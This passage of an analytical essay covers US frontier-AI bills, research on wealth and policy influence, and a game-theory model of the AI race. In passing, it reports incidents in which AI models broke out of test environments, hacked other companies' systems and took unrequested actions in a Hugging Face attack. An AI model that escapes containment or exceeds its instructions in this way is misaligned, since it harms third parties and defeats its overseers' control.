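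The objection about China is harder to answer. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Hot Air cites an index that puts one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, mainly by restricting chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow it to take reasonable precautions. A single index is weak evidence that the lead has disappeared, but his reply depends on export controls that Trump loosened in 2025 and Congress has not yet tightened.

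Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. They think a slower race would still produce systems that nobody can control.

Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Two of Amodei's three reasons against a pause have nothing to do with China, so he would probably not support one even then. His case would then rest on his belief that companies can build such systems safely, which Mowshowitz complains he asserts without argument.

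### Who moved Congress

In the three months after the attack, members of Congress repeatedly cited it but passed nothing. Its effect is easier to see in what they proposed. When Jacobs announced an outline of SAFE on 19 November, she complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. FRONTIER would probably exist without the attack, since its sponsors had published the draft five weeks before it, much as Jones had introduced his oil-spill bill before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject, and the attack may have shortened that time.

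The founders' influence shows most in the design of the bills. The June draft relied on outside auditors. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions and that he was glad the companies wanted regulation. By December, SAFE included provisions to place evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit the pace of development, and Trahan had added audits of self-improvement.

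The dates are consistent with Amodei's first essay having helped, but there are reasons not to give him too much credit. Researchers had been warning about self-improvement for months, and Schiff said he had been studying AI for four years. Schiff had praised monitors inside the companies, but his own bill uses outside organisations. The second essay probably had little effect on SAFE, because the sponsors had released their outline eleven days earlier.

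Employees probably had more influence on the AI companies than on Congress. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. If Amodei is even partly right, workers with rare skills can influence AI companies without a fortune or a vote in Congress. The September resignation also kept AI in the news during the week of Amodei's essay, but no provision in the three bills clearly traces back to the resignation.

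The election weakened support for preempting state AI laws. In June a Democrat had accepted a three-year freeze on state laws because the Republicans controlled Congress and she needed a Republican partner. Two weeks after the election she dropped the freeze, Lieu said he would reject a federal ceiling, and now none of the three bills would override a stronger state law. Concern about AI was widespread before the vote. In a September poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But the June compromise remained in place through the attack, the founders' essays and that poll, and ended only after the Republicans lost their majority.

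## What large studies find about wealth, crises and policy

Famous episodes are a poor guide to how often rich people get the laws they want, because few people write about attempts that failed. Some political scientists have instead counted outcomes across hundreds of policies, most of them far more routine than policies on atomic bombs or rogue AI agents. Their data give a rough idea of how much influence wealthy people usually have.

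### 1,779 survey questions

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known of these studies, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed change in American policy. For each question, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He recorded where 43 prominent interest groups stood and whether the government made the change within four years.

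Gilens and Page put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one regression, which estimates each group's effect when the other two stay the same. They did this because a group can look influential just by agreeing with one that is. On a scale where 0 means no effect, they got 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, even though changes that average citizens supported passed more often. When four in five affluent people favoured a change, the government made it about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when only one in five did.

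Even on these figures, the affluent failed more than half the time to get a change that most of them wanted, although journalists took the figures to mean that the rich rule America.

### How often the rich win

The main criticism was that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same data and found that the two groups agreed on roughly 90% of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time. What inequality the paper found came mostly from the power of the rich to block changes.

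Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, went further in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, arguing that even where the groups differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent.

Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people can get a policy they want without having influenced it. According to Enns's rejoinder, Gilens also denied that the middle class got its way often enough to be content. Gilens and Page defended their study again in May 2016 on the politics blog The Monkey Cage, under a headline about five ways in which their critics were wrong. Good Authority now keeps the post in its archive.

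Counting winners can also mislead, because most proposals fail whoever supports them. In an invented example, 30% of proposals pass regardless of what anyone thinks, and the rich and the middle class disagree about 200 of them. If the rich oppose 120 and favour 80, they "win" 108 times (84 proposals they oppose fail and 24 they favour pass), or 54%, with no influence at all. If they favour the 120 instead, they win only 46%. A figure like 53% is therefore little evidence of influence or its absence. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (2020) tests 22 definitions of disagreement and also concludes that win rates are unreliable. A comparison of how often proposals passed came closer to Gilens and Page's result, since support from the affluent made a difference and support from the middle did not.

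Other critics objected to the regression. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that it tended to greatly underestimate the influence of people on median incomes. Gilens and Page replied that his simulated data did not match their real data.

### The paradox in the data

Enns (2026) returned to the subject with the most serious current objection. Gilens had earlier tried to separate the income groups by keeping only the questions on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* shows that this can hide the influence of the poor through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within two groups disappears when the groups are combined.

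An invented example may help:

| Which group likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 20% |
| The poor | 80% | 30% |

Within each pair of rows, proposals with more support among the poor pass more often. But if each row has the same number of proposals, the average pass rate is 30% at every level of poor people's support, so the poor seem to have no influence.

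In the real data, Gilens kept 723 questions on which the affluent and the poor clearly differed, and estimated responsiveness at 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns added one variable indicating which group liked each proposal more, and the estimates became 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor. He also simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, and Gilens's method still gave 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor.

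This doesn't prove that the poor have equal influence. Enns also simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, and his corrected method wrongly found that it also responded to the poor. The opinions of middle-income and affluent people have a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match), so the data can't show which group politicians follow. The 2014 regression used all the questions and avoids this paradox, but Enns found that its results depend heavily on a guess about how strongly the survey errors for different income groups are correlated.

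One inequality remains after Enns's corrections. At the same level of affluent support, a proposal was more likely to pass if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. In a published exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that this sounded close to the original conclusion. Enns doubted that it gave the affluent an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare spending by $700 million. Passing the cut would have gone against the wishes of most affluent people, even though they disliked it less than the poor did. That is a fair point about very unpopular proposals, but it doesn't explain the pattern, and Enns says that someone should.

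Enns also compared the whole public with organised groups. Public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, and their estimates, 3.11 and 2.37, were too close to tell apart. If this is right, an event that changes what most people want can affect policy even when business groups object.

### Two teachers in Bakersfield

None of these results is about people as rich as Musk or Moskovitz. A family at the 90th percentile made just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. Some political networks of the very rich ask members to give more than that every year. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they could not test this with their data. In the exchange with Gelman, Enns readily agreed that influence probably rises a lot between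 the 90th percentile and the top.

Surveys also include only questions that somebody thought worth asking. A commenter on the exchange suggested, without offering data, that an idea needs support from some faction of the richest 1% to get onto the agenda, and that ordinary politics decides among the ideas on which the 1% disagree. His account fits AI fairly well, since rich donors helped put extinction on the agenda and other rich donors then opposed the bills. If he is right, great wealth has its largest effect on which ideas reach the agenda, and Gilens's data don't capture that effect.

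### What lobbying money buys

For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked lobbyists in Washington what they had been working on and drew 98 issues from the answers. They followed each issue for about four years, under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, and recorded who was on each side and what resources they had.

Nothing changed on roughly 60% of the issues. The side with more money had at most a slight advantage, and support from senior officials predicted success better than money did.

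One reason is that each side in a lobbying fight usually includes both richer and poorer groups. A large company may be allied with a small charity and opposed by another large company, so the money partly cancels out. Defending the existing rules is also easier, since opponents of a new law need only delay it until people lose interest. But when policy did change, the change was often large, which suggests that pressure for reform builds up while change is blocked.

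The best objection is that existing rules may already reflect earlier victories by the rich. If a company won a tax break in 1985 and has kept it ever since, a study of the years around 2000 would find no change, and the company's money would seem to have had no effect. The weak link between money and outcomes is therefore much better evidence about whether money changes policy than about who benefits from existing policy.

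In most years, there has been hardly any federal regulation of frontier AI. A founder who wants a safety law therefore has to change the status quo, which is harder than defending it, however rich he is. A warning event might help him by making it harder for Congress to do nothing, but his money alone probably won't.

### Billionaires who keep quiet

Benjamin Page later studied the 100 richest American billionaires directly, with Jason Seawright and Matthew Lacombe, in the 2018 book *Billionaires and Stealth Politics*. They searched for everything each billionaire had said in public over ten years about taxes, Social Security and a few other subjects, and compared these statements with the billionaires' political donations and other activity.

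Most of the billionaires Page and his co-authors studied had said little or nothing about the policies in question, although many gave money to politicians and groups with clear views on them. Nearly all were silent on Social Security, the public pension system. The researchers called this "stealth politics" and argued that the silence was deliberate, because many of the policies that billionaires paid to promote were unpopular.

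The weakest step in their argument is inferring a donor's motive from a gift. A billionaire who funds a Republican senator may care about taxes and have no opinion on pensions, in which case he isn't hiding a view by staying silent about them. Still, it would be odd if so many people who spend heavily on politics had so little to say about it.

The book also warns against treating famous billionaires as typical. Gates and Bloomberg talk about policy constantly, as do the founders who warn about AI, but judging rich people's influence by them misses the donors who stay out of the news. Even outspoken billionaires may say different things in private. Musk publicly supported California's strict bill in 2024, but he was one of the callers before Trump postponed a much milder order in 2026.

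### When voters start to notice

Pepper Culpepper's 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* explains why silence can be useful. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. He used newspaper coverage to measure public attention.

Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters cared. Politicians had little to gain from learning a dull subject, so they relied on the managers' expertise and often let them draft the rules in private committees. Managers lost some of this advantage when an issue became prominent, because politicians could then win votes by standing up to business, and expertise in takeover law was no longer decisive.

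Culpepper studied a few countries and an unusually technical subject. An issue may also become prominent partly because business is losing control of it, since newspapers write more about an issue once powerful people start to fight over it. But the 2026 midterms fit his account, since the AI industry copied the cryptocurrency industry's election methods on a subject that far more voters cared about and got disappointing results.

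His argument is a problem for the hopeful view that a warning event will help rich backers by making everyone pay attention, because private access to officials is most useful when nobody is paying attention. Morgan's connections helped him in 1907 but counted against him once Congress and the public were interested.

Backers who want what voters already want should lose less influence, because a politician can please both. They may still lose control of the details. Voters who are angry about AI may get a halt to data centres, and a legislature can use public alarm to pass laws it already wanted, as Republican-controlled legislatures did when they loosened gun laws after mass shootings.

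A subject can also be prominent while most of its details remain obscure. By May 2026 Mythos was widely discussed in Washington, but few voters probably had a view on whether the government should get 90 days with a model or 30. Phone calls from rich men preceded a change in this kind of detail. So a warning event may weaken private influence over whether there is a rule, but leave considerable influence over what the rule requires.

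### A race that danger doesn't slow

Companies might also slow down after a warning event without any new law, simply because they are frightened. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that they won't. His model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do. It makes these assumptions:

- Two equally capable players, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy AGI.
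- The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit if the AGI is safe.
- If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.
- More time spent on safety research makes the AGI more likely to be safe.
- A player who holds back should expect the other to deploy.

Suppose safe AGI would be worth 60, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that it is safe. A catastrophe would cost each player 100. Then a warning event convinces both players that it would cost 200:

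| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the rival deploys | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 − 10 − 50 = −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 200 | 30 − 10 − 100 = −80 | −100 | 20 |

Both players expect to lose whatever they do, but they lose less by going first. The expected cost of the catastrophe is the same in both columns, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player will deploy once the value of AGI passes

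*V** = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

where *I* is the cost of deploying, *S* is the share of the benefit that goes to the loser, and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. The cost of a catastrophe does not appear in the formula. In the example *V** is 10/0.5 = 20. A player with no rival would wait until AGI was worth 120 before deploying it, or 220 after the warning event. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. A warning event makes this region larger.

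It can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more those ten points matter. Tan thinks the founders of the AI companies reason like this and names Amodei, Musk and Altman. OpenAI, which was founded as a counterweight to Google, is a fairly good example.

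### How much depends on the assumptions

The last assumption on the list matters most. Tan contrasts his paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which players choose whether to race before the race has started. In that model, a severe enough danger can make restraint stable. With the same numbers, each player gets 0 if both hold back and −30 from deploying, so neither has a reason to deploy as long as it believes the other is waiting. But if a catastrophe would cost only 20, deploying would bring 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, and both would be tempted. A warning event that raised the cost players expect from 20 to 100 could therefore stop the race.

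The two models differ on whether one side's restraint can affect the other's. Tan thinks it is too late for that because the race is already under way. The companies' behaviour in 2026 partly supports him, since their pauses were short and they kept releasing models. But OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work without a law requiring it, which is hard to explain if a player gains nothing by holding back.

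The winner also probably does not take everything. OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's ability within weeks, and on one index a Chinese model was close behind the best American one by late 2026. The leader may gain a lasting advantage later, when AI improves itself, but nobody has seen this happen. If the runner-up keeps a good share of the benefit, *S* is larger and the pressure to go first is weaker.

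Tan treats a warning event as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. It could instead be news about how likely one is, and the effect of that news does not cancel out. If the chance of safety falls from 50% to 25%, *V** rises from 20 to 40, because there is less point in winning a race for something that probably won't work. The Hugging Face attack was arguably this kind of news, because nobody had told the agents to do what they did. The attack would slow a company less if it believed that only its rivals' agents behaved like that.

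Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require whichever player deploys first to put down a deposit beforehand, and keep it if that player deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the first player would pay, so the cost would not cancel out. The deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe to slow the race to the speed that is best for both players together. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much against human extinction, but says a smaller deposit would still help.

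Another remedy is to share the benefit through what Cullen O'Keefe and others have called a windfall clause. If the loser gets half, there is no reason to hurry. In the example above, with a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, a share of about 45% would be enough. Inspections would also help while both sides were far from finishing. Near the end, they might set off a sprint if they showed the slower player that it was about to lose.

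Tan concludes that a warning event "in isolation" will not change the race, and that it matters only if it leads governments to adopt measures like these. This leaves room for the rich backers' hope that the event will produce a law, since a law could work in Tan's model. He rules out the possibility that frightened companies will restrain themselves. He also expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they don't change the payoffs, which is a reason to expect little from the White House accord.

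### Rich people who want rules for themselves

Nobody in this literature has measured what happens when a few very rich people ask the government to restrict their own industry. Gilens and Page had no data on the very rich. Baumgartner and his colleagues compared the resources of opposing sides in policy disputes, but did not separate out companies that wanted to be regulated. The managers Culpepper studied were mostly trying to keep control of their firms, and the billionaires Page and his co-authors studied said too little for anyone to know what they had asked for. Tan's model does not include lobbying.

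The missing case is a company that asks for limits on itself, and it could differ from the usual one in either direction. A safety law would have one fewer opponent than normal, and officials may believe the company's warning more readily because it stands to lose money. But they may also trust the warning less if they suspect the company is trying to shut out competitors.

A proper study would need dated records of what each backer asked for, including in private, and a comparison with similar industries where no rich person asked for anything. AI has perhaps a dozen such backers and has had only a few warning events so far, so it would be hard to rule out chance even with perfect records.
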